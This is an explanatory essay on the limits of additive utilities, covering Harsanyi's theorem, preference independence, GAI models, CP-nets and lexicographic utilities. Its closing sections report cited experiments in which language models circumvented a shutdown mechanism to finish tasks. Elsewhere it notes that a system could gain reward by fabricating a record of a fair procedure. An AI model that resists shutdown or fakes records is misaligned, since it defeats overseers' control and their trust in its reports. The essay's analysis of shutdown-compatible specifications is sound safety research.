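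A preference for variety is a harder case for addition, because no choice of weights can produce it. Suppose someone has two free weekends and would rather spend one hiking and one at the opera, in either order, than do the same thing twice. Together, the two mixed plans contain one hike and one opera on each weekend, and so do the two repetitive plans. The two pairs must therefore have the same total score, so the mixed plans can't both score higher than the repetitive ones.

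Heathwood reports one reply to such cases, that variety is useful only as a means. On this view, doing the same thing twice is boring, and the boredom already lowers the value of the second weekend. This is probably correct for the opera, so a sum over felt enjoyment may work where a sum over activities doesn't. Chappell tries to block the same reply about improving lives by supposing that two lives contain moments that feel exactly the same, but in a different order. He thinks many people would still prefer the life that improves, because they care about the story of their lives as well as how each moment feels.

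### Replaying the best experience

Eliezer Yudkowsky has a thought experiment in which no one gets bored. In the version in the LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value*, a future that kept all our values except novelty might contain only individuals who replay one optimal experience for eternity.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. Let $f(m)$ be the value of a moment $m$, and score a future of $T$ moments by

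$$V = f(m_1) + f(m_2) + \dots + f(m_T).$$

The highest possible total comes from finding the moment with the highest $f$ and repeating it $T$ times. Boredom doesn't prevent this, because a powerful system could erase the memory of each replay before starting the next. Age weights don't prevent it either, as long as the same experience ranks highest at every age.

Most people find this future dreadful, even though no moment in it could be improved. A strict hedonist can reply that only an outside observer minds, since the people living in it never notice anything wrong. But anyone who accepts that reply must also accept that one afternoon, repeated forever, is as good as life can get, and few people would choose that for their children.

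The wiki uses the example to argue more broadly that leaving out even a small part of our values could ruin the result, just as dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly doesn't connect you to someone who is 90% like your friend. A designer can't fix the omission just by adding novelty to the list of things to score. A judge can assess most items on such a list, such as pleasantness, from the moment alone, but she needs a record of the earlier moments to tell whether a moment is new. Once each moment's description includes that record, a sum over moments can reward novelty too, much as the cleaning robot could earn its points for first visits once it kept a record of the rooms.

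### Harsanyi's theorem

Adding up persons has a much better defence than adding up features or moments. In 1955 Harsanyi proved that a weighted sum follows from these premises:

1. Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.
2. The social ranking of lotteries, which an impartial observer might use, satisfies the same axioms.
3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the social ranking is indifferent between them too. This is a Pareto condition, a rule that ties the social ranking to what everyone agrees on.

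The social utility of an outcome $x$ must then have the form

$$U(x) = a_1u_1(x) + a_2u_2(x) + \dots + a_nu_n(x) + b,$$

where $u_i$ is the utility function of person $i$. *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* uses a stronger Pareto condition, on which an option is better overall if it is better for someone and worse for no one. That makes all the weights positive.

The proof starts from the Pareto condition, which implies that two lotteries have the same social value if they give everyone the same expected utilities. The social value of a lottery therefore depends only on the list of those expected utilities. The other two premises imply that a mixture of two lotteries has the average of their lists and the average of their social values, both weighted by the mixing probabilities. Social value must then be a weighted sum of the individual expected utilities plus a constant,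 because no other function of the list preserves these averages for every mixture.

Suppose a planner instead judges each outcome by how the worse-off person fares. She can toss a coin to decide whether Anna or Ben gets a prize worth 100, leaving the other with nothing, or she can give each of them a prize worth 40. Anna and Ben both prefer the coin toss, which is worth 50 on average to each. But the planner scores both results of the toss at 0 and the two smaller prizes at 40, so she chooses the smaller prizes. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the point to an AI system that must combine everyone's preferences, and warns that any rule except a weighted sum can lead to a choice that is bad for everyone.

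The planner could avoid this by choosing the lottery that gives the worse-off person the highest expected utility. The coin toss then scores 50 and beats the small prizes. But each of its possible results scores 0, so the social ranking violates the independence axiom. Critics of the sum usually reject this premise because they think a fair toss can be better than handing the prize to either person.

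Amartya Sen made a different criticism. Harsanyi took his theorems as a new foundation for utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being, but Sen considered them hardly relevant to social ethics, according to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018). *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains what John Broome calls the standard objection, which is that the utilities in the theorem come from people's choices between lotteries and may not measure well-being at all. If everyone is cautious, so that a person with well-being $w$ has utility $\sqrt{w}$, then two people at 50 each have a total utility of 14.1, while one at 100 and one at 0 have a total of 10. A utilitarian who adds up well-being would call these outcomes equally good.

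This is a serious objection to Harsanyi's utilitarianism but not to additivity, because a sum of square roots is still a sum with one term per person.

The theorem also doesn't fix the size of the weights, so it doesn't settle how to compare one person's gain with another's. Broome answers, as Nebel describes in a comment on *Other-centered ethics*, that the theorem itself provides the basis for comparison. When we judge that a benefit to Anna counts for more than a benefit to Ben, we are also deciding how to put their utilities on the same scale. That makes the formula consistent, but someone still has to judge whose benefit counts for more.

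Harsanyi's conclusion doesn't restrict what each person's utility depends on. Anna's utility can depend on whether her shoes match her coat and whether her life gets better with time, so Moore and Chappell could both accept the theorem. Her utility can also fall when Ben gets a pay rise, if she is envious. Utilities add up across persons, but it doesn't follow that one can score Anna's circumstances without looking at Ben's.

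### Adding more people

Harsanyi's original theorem assumes a fixed population. Chappell's argument about populations concerns adding people, so the two don't directly conflict.

Chappell's target is the Repugnant Conclusion, which Derek Parfit drew from total utilitarianism. If we add up well-being, then for any flourishing population, some vastly larger population of lives barely worth living is better. Parfit pictured those lives as nothing but muzak and potatoes. Chappell thinks that much of the repugnance comes from the repetition, and suggests that the larger world would no longer seem so bad if each of those modest lives contributed something distinctive. He therefore proposes a diversity principle, on which the less distinct things are, the less they count.

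One objection to the principle is that it seems to imply that torturing a billion people might be no worse than torturing one. Chappell answers that real people have different memories and thoughts, so their experiences are never duplicates. To find true duplicates, he has to imagine a conscious computer program run many times. Suppose you are such a program and are about to be copied, with 95 copies living through one future and five more each living through a different one. Would you rather improve the future shared by the 95 or the other five futures? Choosing the five shows a strong commitment to diversity, but Chappell admits that it is hard to have clear intuitions about this case.

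Chappell's case is weaker for persons than for moments. Someone who replays one afternoon forever loses the rest of a possible life, but a duplicate in pain doesn't suffer less because another copy feels the same. Chappell also describes an opposing view, personalism, which holds that something can be bad only if it is bad for someone. A personalist can agree with him that a life is more than the sum of its moments, because those moments all belong to one person. But they can still deny that a population has any value beyond what its members' lives are worth to them.

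### Evidence from judgements

The arguments so far rely on what people think after reflection, but psychologists have also measured how people judge wholes. In the 1960s Norman Anderson asked people to rate how likeable someone would be, given a short list of adjectives. Adding two mildly favourable adjectives to two very favourable ones slightly lowered the ratings, though it should have raised them if people were summing the values of the adjectives.

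A plain average would explain the fall, but it would also imply that four very favourable adjectives are no better than two, and people rated four higher. Anderson's averaging model handles both results by including the neutral impression that people start with. If $s_0$ is that first impression, $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the values of the adjectives, and each has a weight $w$, the rating is

$$R = \frac{w_0s_0 + w_1s_1 + \dots + w_ns_n}{w_0 + w_1 + \dots + w_n}.$$

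Suppose the starting impression is 50, a very favourable adjective is worth 90, a mild one is worth 60, and all the weights are equal. Two very favourable adjectives then give a rating of 77 and four give 82, but two very favourable and two mild ones give only 70.

Anderson's result is good evidence that people don't form impressions by adding, but it is weak evidence about what they value. His participants were estimating a quality of a stranger from a few clues, and averaging is often the right way to estimate something. Someone who averages the readings of three thermometers is estimating the temperature, and her method doesn't show how she values heat. To learn what people value, one would have to ask whether they would rather have a friend with the two extra virtues or an otherwise identical friend without them.

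The best-known experiment on moments comes closer to measuring what people want. In 1993 Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had 32 participants hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In a longer trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Given the choice of which trial to repeat, 22 participants picked the longer one.

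A sum over moments can't explain this, because the longer trial contains all the pain of the shorter one and more. Kahneman argues that people remember an episode mainly by its worst moment and its end, and largely ignore its duration. Suppose the pain is 8 out of 10 for the first minute and then falls steadily to 5 over the next 30 seconds. Summed over seconds, the pain is 480 in the shorter trial and 675 in the longer one, but the average of the worst and final moments falls from 8 to 6.5.

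Kahneman and his colleagues considered the choice a mistake. Chappell argues that we should take the participants at their word. Most of them said that the longer trial caused less overall discomfort, and he thinks they meant that it was less unpleasant as a whole, not that its moments added up to less discomfort. At any moment during the trial, they would have wanted the pain to stop, but people generally trust their considered preferences over their momentary ones, as they do when they sit through a dental appointment.

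Chappell is right that the choice alone doesn't prove an error. But it doesn't prove much about values either, because the participants chose from memory, and he concedes that some had made plain factual mistakes about the trials. Whether such choices reflect values or errors matters in practice, because a dentist paid according to how patients later rated their visits could earn more by ending each visit with a few unnecessary minutes of milder pain.

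A better experiment would give the participants accurate information before they chose. They could record their pain every few seconds during both trials, then see the two records side by side with the shared first minute marked. If most switched to the shorter trial, the original choice came from misremembering the pain. If they still wanted the extra thirty seconds, Chappell would have much better evidence that people value an episode as a whole.

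## What can a weighted sum of features express?

A designer who accepts that some values interact still needs a formula for them, and a weighted sum is the easiest to write. How much it can express depends on what counts as a feature and on whether the score must rank gambles as well as known outcomes.

### Rankings that no sum fits

*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) uses the common example of a diner who prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish. No sum that gives each wine and each dish a fixed number can represent this ranking, because red would need a higher number than white with meat and a lower one with fish.

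Any additive ranking satisfies preferential independence, which *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) defines for a group of features. If one setting of the group is better than another for some values of the remaining features, it must be better for all values of them. The diner's preferences violate this for a single feature, the wine, because which wine is better depends on the other features.

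Some violations are harder to spot. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2016) describes a school that emphasizes science and compares students by three marks, each out of 100.

| Student | Maths | Physics | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 90 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 90 |
| C | 80 | 90 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 90 |

A and B are both weak at maths, so the school looks for strength in the other science and prefers A. C and D are both good at maths, so the school looks at languages instead and prefers D. In a weighted sum, the maths marks cancel within each pair, and A beats B exactly when C beats D, so no weighted sum can express both preferences.

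Yet a higher mark in any subject can always count in a student's favour at this school. A designer who checked the subjects one at a time would find nothing odd, and might wrongly conclude that a weighted sum would be enough.

### A test with gambles

Other rankings are additive only when there is no risk. The sum of the logarithms of length and width no longer matches the farmer's preferences once she faces gambles, though some other additive score might do better.

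A pair of gambles rules that out. Suppose each side of the field is either 1 or 3 hundred metres long, so that the area in hectares is length times width. One gamble gives an even chance of a 3-by-3 field or a 1-by-1 field, which averages (9 + 1)/2 = 5 hectares. The other gives an even chance of a 3-by-1 field or a 1-by-3 field, which is 3 hectares either way. The farmer prefers the gamble that averages 5. But in both gambles the length has an even chance of being 1 or 3, and so does the width, so any additive score gives both the same expected value:

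$$\tfrac12\left[u_1(1) + u_1(3) + u_2(1) + u_2(3)\right].$$

The general version of this test is called additive independence. Features are additively independent if a person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each feature, taken by itself, the same probabilities. *GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation* (Gonzales and Perny, 2005) cites a proof that an expected-utility maximiser's utility function is a sum of single-feature terms exactly when the features are additively independent. With two levels per feature, the test also measures the interaction. For the farmer's field, the gap between the two gambles is 5 − 3 = 2, which is half the interaction of 9 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 4.

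The test shows that a sum cannot capture whether things go wrong together. Suppose a hospital has two generators, each of which fails on one day in ten, and needs only one of them. The hospital loses power one day in ten if they always fail on the same days, but never if they always fail on different days. A score that adds a term for each generator rates the two arrangements equally, whatever the weights. Boutilier (2014), in *CSC2534 Lecture3*, gives a less extreme pair of lotteries, in which one feature occurs 60% of the time and another 30%. In one lottery the rarer feature occurs only alongside the more common one, and in the other the two are statistically independent, but an additive score must also rate these lotteries equally.

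The farmer's preferences have a weaker kind of independence, called utility independence. Her attitude to gambles over length is the same whatever the width. Wellman and Doyle argue that anyone who gives a feature its own utility function already assumes that the feature has this property. When every feature has it, the overall utility is multilinear, meaning that it adds and multiplies the single-feature scores, as the farmer's area multiplies length by width.

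Multiplying a food score by a wine score can't represent every preference over dinners, however. Gonzales and Perny describe a diner who is indifferent between lamb and vegetables with white wine, prefers lamb to vegetables with red wine, and likes beef least with either. Food matters to this diner with white wine, since beef is worse, so the tie there means lamb and vegetables must have the same food score. They would then also tie with red wine, which contradicts the diner's preference for lamb. Gonzales and Perny point out that these tastes are not irrational.

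### Checklists with "and", "or" and "not"

For yes/no features, there is a complete answer to what a weighted checklist can express. Uckelman and colleagues, who add up the weights of the goals an outcome satisfies, treat each goal as a statement about its features. They prove that restrictions on the statements and the weights correspond to familiar kinds of function:

| Statements allowed | Weights allowed | What the list can express |
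|---|---|---|
| Single features and their negations | Any | Exactly the additive functions |
| Any statement without "not" | Zero or more | Exactly the monotone functions that never go below zero |
| Features joined by "and" | Any | Every function |

(The last two rows also allow a constant, as a goal that every outcome satisfies.)

A list of weighted features is still a weighted sum if it includes negations of single features. For example, giving 7 points for the absence of noise is the same as giving every outcome 7 points and subtracting 7 when there is noise.

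One half of the result about monotone functions is easy to see. If a statement contains no "not", adding a feature can never turn it from true to false, so with non-negative weights the total can't fall. The other half is more surprising, because it covers every non-negative monotone function, however strongly its features interact. Suppose a traveller needs to reach an airport. A bus is worth 2, a train 5 and a taxi 6, and having several of them available is worth only as much as the best one. Three goals express this:

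- "bus, train or taxi", worth 2
- "train or taxi", worth 3
- "taxi", worth 1

With a bus and a train available, the traveller satisfies the first two goals and gets 5, as she should.

If she may only use "and", she needs seven weights to express the same preferences. Bus gets 2, train 5 and taxi 6. Bus and train together get −2, bus and taxi −2, train and taxi −5, and all three together 2. Three of these weights are negative, although an extra option never makes the traveller worse off. A negative weight on a combination may therefore only correct for counting two substitutes twice, and doesn't mean that the combination is bad.

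Restricting the connectives can also make simple-looking preferences impossible to express. Suppose a left shoe and a right shoe are worth 1 together, while either alone, or neither, is worth 0. *Expressive Power of Weighted Propositional Formulas for Cardinal Preference Modelling* (Chevaleyre, Endriss and Lang, 2006) shows that no list of "or" statements with positive weights can express this, even if the statements may contain "not". Every such statement is true in at least two of the four possible cases, so it is true in at least one of the three that should score 0. Any positive weight would raise that case's score above 0, and with no statements the pair would score 0 too.

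The result about monotone functions applies to rubrics, the checklists that developers use to grade a language model's answers. If a rubric only awards points for things an answer contains, no choice of weights can lower an answer's score for containing too much.

### Working out the weight of a combination

Suppose two painkillers give 2 and 3 points of relief when a patient takes them separately. Taken together they interfere with each other and give 1 point, and taking neither gives 0. The weight of each combination follows from the Möbius formula, which Uckelman and colleagues use for goals that join features by "and":

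$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |T|}\, u(T).$$

Here $S$ is a set of features, $u(T)$ is the utility when exactly the features in $T$ are present, and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The formula adds $u(S)$ itself, subtracts the utilities of the sets with one feature fewer, adds those with two fewer, and so on. For the painkillers it gives:

- neither: 0
- the first: 2 − 0 = 2
- the second: 3 − 0 = 3
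- both: 1 − 2 − 3 + 0 = −4

A patient who takes both collects all these weights, and 0 + 2 + 3 − 4 = 1, as required.

These are the only weights that work in this notation, but other notations allow different ones. If goals may contain "not", a designer could give 2 points for "the first without the second", 3 for "the second without the first" and 1 for "both". Every weight is now positive, and every patient gets the same score as before. So anyone checking whether a checklist can penalise an excess has to look for "not" as well as negative weights.

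Interactions can involve more than two features. If a safe opens only with three keys at once, and is worth 1 when open, the formula gives a weight of 1 to the three keys together and 0 to each key and each pair of keys. A researcher who studied the keys two at a time, with the third always missing, would find no interaction.

Interactions among many features are also hard to measure. The formula uses $2^k$ judgements to find the weight of a combination of $k$ features, and their errors accumulate. If each judgement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the error in the weight of a pair has a standard deviation of 2 points. For a combination of ten features it is 32 points, which would obscure most real effects.

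### The price of generality

With 20 yes/no features, and leaving out the constant, the number of weights depends on the largest combination the designer allows:

| Largest combination | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Single features | 20 |
| Pairs | 210 |
| Triples | 1,350 |
| All 20 features | 1,048,575 |

At ten seconds per weight, a person could supply the 210 weights for 20 single features and their pairs in 35 minutes. Supplying a weight for every combination of the 20 features would take 364 eight-hour days.

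Wellman and Doyle note that multilinear utilities also need a number of scaling constants that grows like $2^n$ for $n$ features. In a multiplicative form, the number of constants grows only in proportion to $n$, but every group of features must be utility independent of the rest.

Stopping at pairs is a sensible default if the designer knows nothing about which features interact. Pairwise terms can represent the tea, wine and painkiller examples, but not the safe. Usually, though, the designer knows something about the interactions. Most of the 190 possible pairs will have no interaction worth mentioning, and a few groups of three or four features may have a strong one. A fixed limit on group size therefore gives weights to many pairs that don't need them and can leave out larger groups that do.

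### Grouping the features that interact

Generalised additive independence, or GAI, lets the designer say which features belong together. The utility is still a sum, but each term may depend on a small group of features, and the groups may overlap. Gonzales and Perny use a menu in which the choice of starter depends on the main course, the choice of wine depends on the main course, and the dessert depends on nothing else:

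$$u = u_1(\text{starter, main}) + u_2(\text{main, wine}) + u_3(\text{dessert}).$$

With five options for each of the four items, there are 625 possible menus, but specifying the three terms takes only 25 + 25 + 5 = 55 numbers. Their sum can represent the preferences of the diner who matches wine to food, because one term depends on both the main course and the wine.

The test for this form extends the one for ordinary addition. By a theorem of Peter Fishburn's, stated in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012), such a sum exists exactly when the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each group of features the same probabilities. The menu formula would fail if the diner cared whether a heavy starter tended to come with a heavy dessert, because no term contains both starter and dessert.

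This flexibility makes the individual terms hard to interpret. Suppose the designer adds 10 points to every entry for fish in the starter term and subtracts 10 from every entry for fish in the wine term. Every menu's total stays the same. But someone who reads only the starter term will now think the diner loves fish, and someone who reads only the wine term will think the opposite. Braziunas and Boutilier conclude that the values in a single term have no independent meaning when terms share features. This is a problem for a specification that people are supposed to check, because a reviewer can't approve it one term at a time.

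Grabisch and Labreuche show that a term can even fall as its features improve while the total never does. They also prove a partial remedy. If the features take finitely many values, no interaction involves more than two of them, and improving any one feature never lowers the total, then the total can always be divided into non-negative terms that never fall as their features improve. A reviewer can read those terms more safely, and a designer who wants to guarantee monotonicity can check each term, so the number of conditions grows with the square of the number of features instead of exponentially.

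Questions to the user can also be limited to a few features. To find the values in one term, Braziunas and Boutilier hold the other features that share a term with any of its features at default values. The user then compares gambles over a few features instead of complete outcomes. Some questions about complete outcomes are still needed to put the terms on a common scale. They tried the method on a configuration problem with 26 features and found it fast enough for interactive use.

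### Preferences without numbers

*Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) observes that it is often more natural to say "I prefer red wine to white wine" than to rate red at 0.7 and white at 0.4. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, records only comparisons like the first. For each feature, the user names the other features that affect her preference about it, called its parents, and ranks the feature's values for each combination of the parents' values, with everything else equal.

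In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, white wine with fish soup, and red wine with vegetable soup. The soup is called the parent of the wine because the preferred wine depends on the soup. A program can find the best dinner by choosing the soup and then the wine that suits it. Choosing each feature after its parents works for any number of features and takes time proportional to that number, as long as no feature is its own ancestor.

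These statements rank all four dinners. From best to worst, they are fish soup with white wine, fish soup with red, vegetable soup with red, and vegetable soup with white. The diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup when both come with red wine, even though the diner would rather have white with fish soup. Soup therefore matters more than wine, though the diner never said so. A parent always takes priority over its children in this way, whether or not the user meant it to.

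That priority leads to a contradiction when someone only wants features to match. Suppose a diner doesn't mind whether he eats meat or fish, as long as the wine suits it, and the main course is the parent of the wine. Meat with red beats meat with white, which ties with fish with white because he is indifferent between the two foods. Fish with white beats fish with red, which ties with meat with red, so meat with red is better than itself. Boutilier and colleagues suggest treating food and wine as a single feature with four values, which works for a dinner but loses much of the saving when many features have to match.

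CP-nets are therefore good for finding the best outcome but much less good for expressing values in general. *Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings* points out that simple CP-nets without cycles can't represent most complete rankings, whereas GAI utilities can. CP-nets also have no numbers, so they can't be used to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss. Finding the best outcome is easy, but *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* reports that determining whether one given outcome is better than another is NP-hard.

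### Weights for groups of criteria

The school with the three marks has a simpler problem than the diner, because a higher mark never hurts. A formula called the Choquet integral suits such cases. It gives a weight to every group of subjects as well as to each subject alone. Suppose the school chooses these weights:

| Group | Weight |
|---|---|
| Maths | 0.4 |
| Physics | 0.4 |
| Languages | 0.3 |
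| Maths and physics | 0.5 |
| Maths and languages | 0.8 |
| Physics and languages | 0.8 |
| All three | 1 |

To score a student, the school starts with her lowest mark. It adds the gap between her lowest and middle marks, multiplied by the weight of her two best subjects as a group. Then it adds the gap between her middle and highest marks, multiplied by the weight of her best subject.

Student A has 40 in maths, 60 in languages and 90 in physics, so she scores 40 + 20 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.4 = 68. The same steps give B 65, C 74 and D 79. A ranks above B and D above C, and no sum could produce both rankings. This method can because maths and physics together have a weight of 0.5, well below the sum of their separate weights, so being good at a second science adds little.

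The score never falls when a mark rises, provided that no group weighs less than a smaller group inside it. If each group's weight is the sum of its single weights, the formula reduces to a weighted average. If every group except the full one weighs 0, it reduces to the student's lowest mark. The Choquet integral can therefore express many rules between an average and a minimum, but because it is monotone in the marks, it can't express the preferences in the painkiller and wine examples.

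It also needs all the criteria on one scale, which Grabisch and Labreuche count as the drawback of such models. GAI utilities don't share this drawback. To find a student's lowest mark, the school has to decide that 40 in maths is worse than 60 in languages, which is reasonable for marks out of 100. But a planner who scores bridges on cost and safety would first have to say which price is exactly as good as which accident rate, and few planners could give an answer they would defend. As criteria are added, the number of group weights also grows as fast as the number of conjunction weights, unless the designer again restricts the interactions to pairs.

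### A compromise that no weights select

A sum that gives each numerical feature a fixed weight has a further limit. Suppose a town is choosing between three plans for a piece of land and scores each plan out of 10 for housing and out of 10 for parkland. Filling the land with flats scores (10, 0), and making it all a park scores (0, 10). A mixed plan scores (4, 4), because access roads take up some of the space. Many residents would prefer the mixed plan.

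No choice of weights selects the mixed plan. If housing has weight $w$ and parkland has weight $1 - w$, the flats score $10w$, the park scores $10(1 - w)$ and the mixed plan scores 4. Either the flats or the park always scores at least 5, so the mixed plan never wins. If a planner slowly raised the weight on housing, the choice would jump from all park to all flats at $w = 0.5$. Had the mixed plan scored (6, 6), it would have won for any weight between 0.4 and 0.6. A weighted sum cannot select a compromise that lies below the straight line between the extremes, as (4, 4) does. Ranking each plan by its lower score does select the mixed plan, because its lower score is 4 and the lower score of each other plan is 0.

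Peter Vamplew and colleagues build on this limit in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (2018). They argue that an AI system has to respect ethical, legal and safety requirements that can conflict, and that maximising a single expected utility doesn't support such decisions well enough. They propose vector utilities, which keep a separate number for each objective, and a non-linear rule for choosing between actions.

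The example is a good argument against fixed weights, but not against using a single number, since the lower of the two scores is itself a single number. A designer can often favour compromises with a sum by giving each objective diminishing returns. For example, adding the square roots of the scores gives the mixed plan 2 + 2 = 4 and each extreme plan about 3.2. But no such sum can exactly reproduce the minimum rule. In a sum, raising parkland from 5 to 9 must add the same amount whatever the housing score is. Under the minimum rule, it adds nothing when housing scores 1 and adds 4 when housing scores 9.

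Risk also complicates vector utilities, as it did with the prizes for Anna and Ben. If the planner applies the minimum rule to average scores, a coin toss between the flats and the park beats the mixed plan by 5 to 4, even though the toss always leaves the town with no homes or no park.

A better reason to keep the scores separate is that people change their minds about the rule for combining them. A town that has recorded only a total of 8 can't tell whether a plan scored (4, 4) or (8, 0). If it has kept both scores, it can switch from a sum to a minimum without rescoring any plans.

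## What can a score for each outcome not express?

If a designer gives every possible outcome its own score, the scores can capture any interaction between features. But the system still scores each outcome on its own, and under uncertainty it rates an action by the average score of the outcomes that might follow. Such scores are a poor way to express some human preferences. People care whether everyone had a fair chance, and they treat some harms as too serious for any benefit to outweigh. Sometimes they can't rank two options, or they want several answers that differ from each other.

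### A coin toss between two patients

Anna and Ben are equally ill, and a hospital has one dose of a drug that would cure either of them. Many people think the hospital should toss a coin instead of just giving the dose to Anna. The economist Peter Diamond used a similar case against Harsanyi's theorem in 1967.

Since the two claims are equal, curing Anna and curing Ben should get the same score, say 10. A coin toss for the dose then has an expected score of 5 + 5 = 10, the same as giving it to Anna. No other scores would put the toss above both alternatives, because the average of two scores can't be higher than both. Preferring the toss also violates the independence axiom, which is why Harsanyi's critics usually reject that axiom.

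A toss can prevent favouritism and reassure the public, and a score can count those effects directly. But the toss seems to matter for another reason too. Even if the doctor has no bias and nobody ever finds out how she chose, giving the dose to Anna without a toss still seems to leave Ben with a complaint, because he never had a chance.

The hospital could instead require that each patient have at least a 40% chance of treatment. In a constrained decision process, a system maximises one expected score while keeping other expected quantities within limits like this one. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) points out that the best policy under such constraints may have to randomise. The 40% minimum applies to the lottery as a whole, so scores for the two cures cannot express it.

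### Putting the toss into the outcome

The standard reply is that the hospital's descriptions of the outcomes are too brief because they leave out how the patient was chosen. If "Anna gets the dose after a fair toss" scores 10 and "Anna gets the dose because the doctor picked her" scores 9, and likewise for Ben, then the toss scores higher than the doctor's pick.

This reply also solves a puzzle from the economist Mark Machina. A mother has one treat for two children, and she would rather toss a coin than choose between them. Abigail wins the toss. Her brother Benjamin then points out that their mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, so she should toss again. If the mother ignores the past, she has no answer to him, now or after the next toss. If the first toss is part of the outcome, she can reply that Abigail has already won fairly.

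The hospital now has to score four outcomes instead of two, which is a minor drawback. A bigger one is that someone has to observe the procedure. A camera on the ward can show who got the dose, but not whether the coin was fair or whether the doctor kept tossing it until she liked the result. A system that earns the extra point from a written record could get it by writing that record itself, even if no fair toss took place.

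The redescription also weakens the case for expected utility. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem assumes preferences over every lottery that can be built from the outcomes. One such lottery gives "Anna gets the dose after a fair toss" with certainty, but a toss that Anna is certain to win isn't fair. The hospital can still use its scores of 10 and 9, but it can't derive them all from choices that anyone could face.

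### Penalties and absolute priority

A developer might want an AI system never to leak a patient's records, whatever it could gain by doing so. The usual way to express this in a score is to give a leak a large negative value, such as −1,000. An action that raises the risk of a leak by 0.05 percentage points then lowers the expected score by 0.0005 × 1,000 = 0.5, so a benefit of 1 outweighs the added risk.

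A penalty of 10,000 would raise the expected penalty to 5 and rule this action out, but the system would still accept an added risk of 0.005 percentage points for the same benefit. With a penalty of $P$, a benefit of $b$ justifies any added risk below $b/P$, so every finite penalty permits some added risk. This follows from the continuity axiom, which also makes a small enough risk of death worth taking for ten dollars.

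In a small and familiar setting, a large enough penalty may give the same choices as absolute priority. For example, a penalty above 1,000,000 does so if no benefit exceeds 100 and any two actions with different risks differ by at least 0.01 percentage points. Shakerinava and colleagues also accept that a simple score may be enough when the designer knows the environment and it doesn't change. But designers of general-purpose systems rarely know the largest possible benefit or the smallest difference in risk.

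### Lexicographic utilities

The alternative is to use two numbers and compare them the way a dictionary orders words, using the second only to break ties in the first. If safety comes first, an action with a 99.9% chance of being safe and a benefit of 1 beats one with a 99.8% chance and a benefit of a million. Decision theorists call such utilities non-Archimedean, because gains in the second number, however many, never add up to a gain in the first.

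No single score can give the same ranking if both quantities vary continuously, as the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954. Suppose a score $u(s, b)$ ranked every combination of safety $s$ and benefit $b$, each between 0 and 1. More benefit is better at any level of safety, so there is a gap on the number line between $u(s, 0)$ and $u(s, 1)$. The gap for a higher level of safety must lie entirely above the gap for a lower one, so no two gaps overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, so each level of safety would have a fraction of its own. But a numbered list can include all the fractions and can't include all the numbers between 0 and 1, so there are too few fractions for every level of safety to have its own.

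Also in 1954, Melvin Hausner dropped the continuity axiom from expected utility. He showed that if preferences over lotteries satisfy the other three axioms, a list of numbers for each outcome can represent them. Each number is averaged as usual, and the lists are compared lexicographically. His theorem does not determine how many numbers the lists need.

Shakerinava and colleagues settle this for one important case by adding a "Safety First" axiom. It describes an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. If continuity holds among the safe outcomes, two numbers per outcome are then enough. The disaster gets (−1, 0), and a safe outcome gets (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility. A lottery's first number is therefore minus its probability of disaster, and the second ranks lotteries with the same probability of disaster.

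The difference appears when planning a path to a target that lies beyond an unsafe region. With a penalty, the best path cuts through part of the region to save distance. A constraint that tolerates a little risk has the same result. The lexicographic rule picks the shortest path that stays entirely outside the region.

The theory also extends to sequences of decisions where past events don't affect preferences about what comes next. Under a mild condition on discounting, there is a best policy that never randomises, whatever the starting point. Lexicographic utilities therefore don't help Ben, because they give up continuity but keep independence.

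### Priority for shutdown instructions

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, December 2025) applies this idea to a well-known safety problem. It considers a system that should shut down when a person tells it to, never block or cause a shutdown against her wishes, and otherwise do its tasks well. The paper cites experiments in which language models including GPT-5 and Grok 4 sometimes got around a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

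In their model, an action has two parts: whether the system shuts down and which task it carries out. They assume that the person's preferences about each part don't depend on the other, so the utility is a sum of two terms. They prove that the system can meet both shutdown requirements only if the shutdown term depends on the instruction. A system that always prefers to stay on will block a requested shutdown, and one that always prefers to be off will shut down when nobody asked.

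The shutdown term, a bonus for following the shutdown instruction, also has to outweigh whatever the system could gain by staying on. If the best and worst ways to do a task differ by 10 points, a bonus of 11 is enough for one task, but with three tasks the system might gain 30 points by staying on. The bonus therefore has to grow with the number of tasks, which the designer may not know. An infinite bonus would give an obedient system no reason to do its task well, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 7.

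A two-level lexicographic utility solves both problems. Its first number is 1 if the system follows the instruction and 0 if it doesn't, and its second is the value of the tasks. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this utility meets all their requirements for any number of tasks.

The word "requires" in the paper's title is a bit strong, since a large finite bonus would have the same effect for any system with a known limit on its tasks. The result covers only what a specification can state, and the paper leaves the question of how to train a system to follow it for future work.

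### The price of strict priority

Strict priority is much more demanding once actions carry risk. Benavoli and colleagues themselves give the example of a robot that can't fetch coffee by car if "do not kill" is at the top level, because driving always has some chance of killing someone. They think shutdown is more tractable, because the instruction is clear and people can plan for its consequences.

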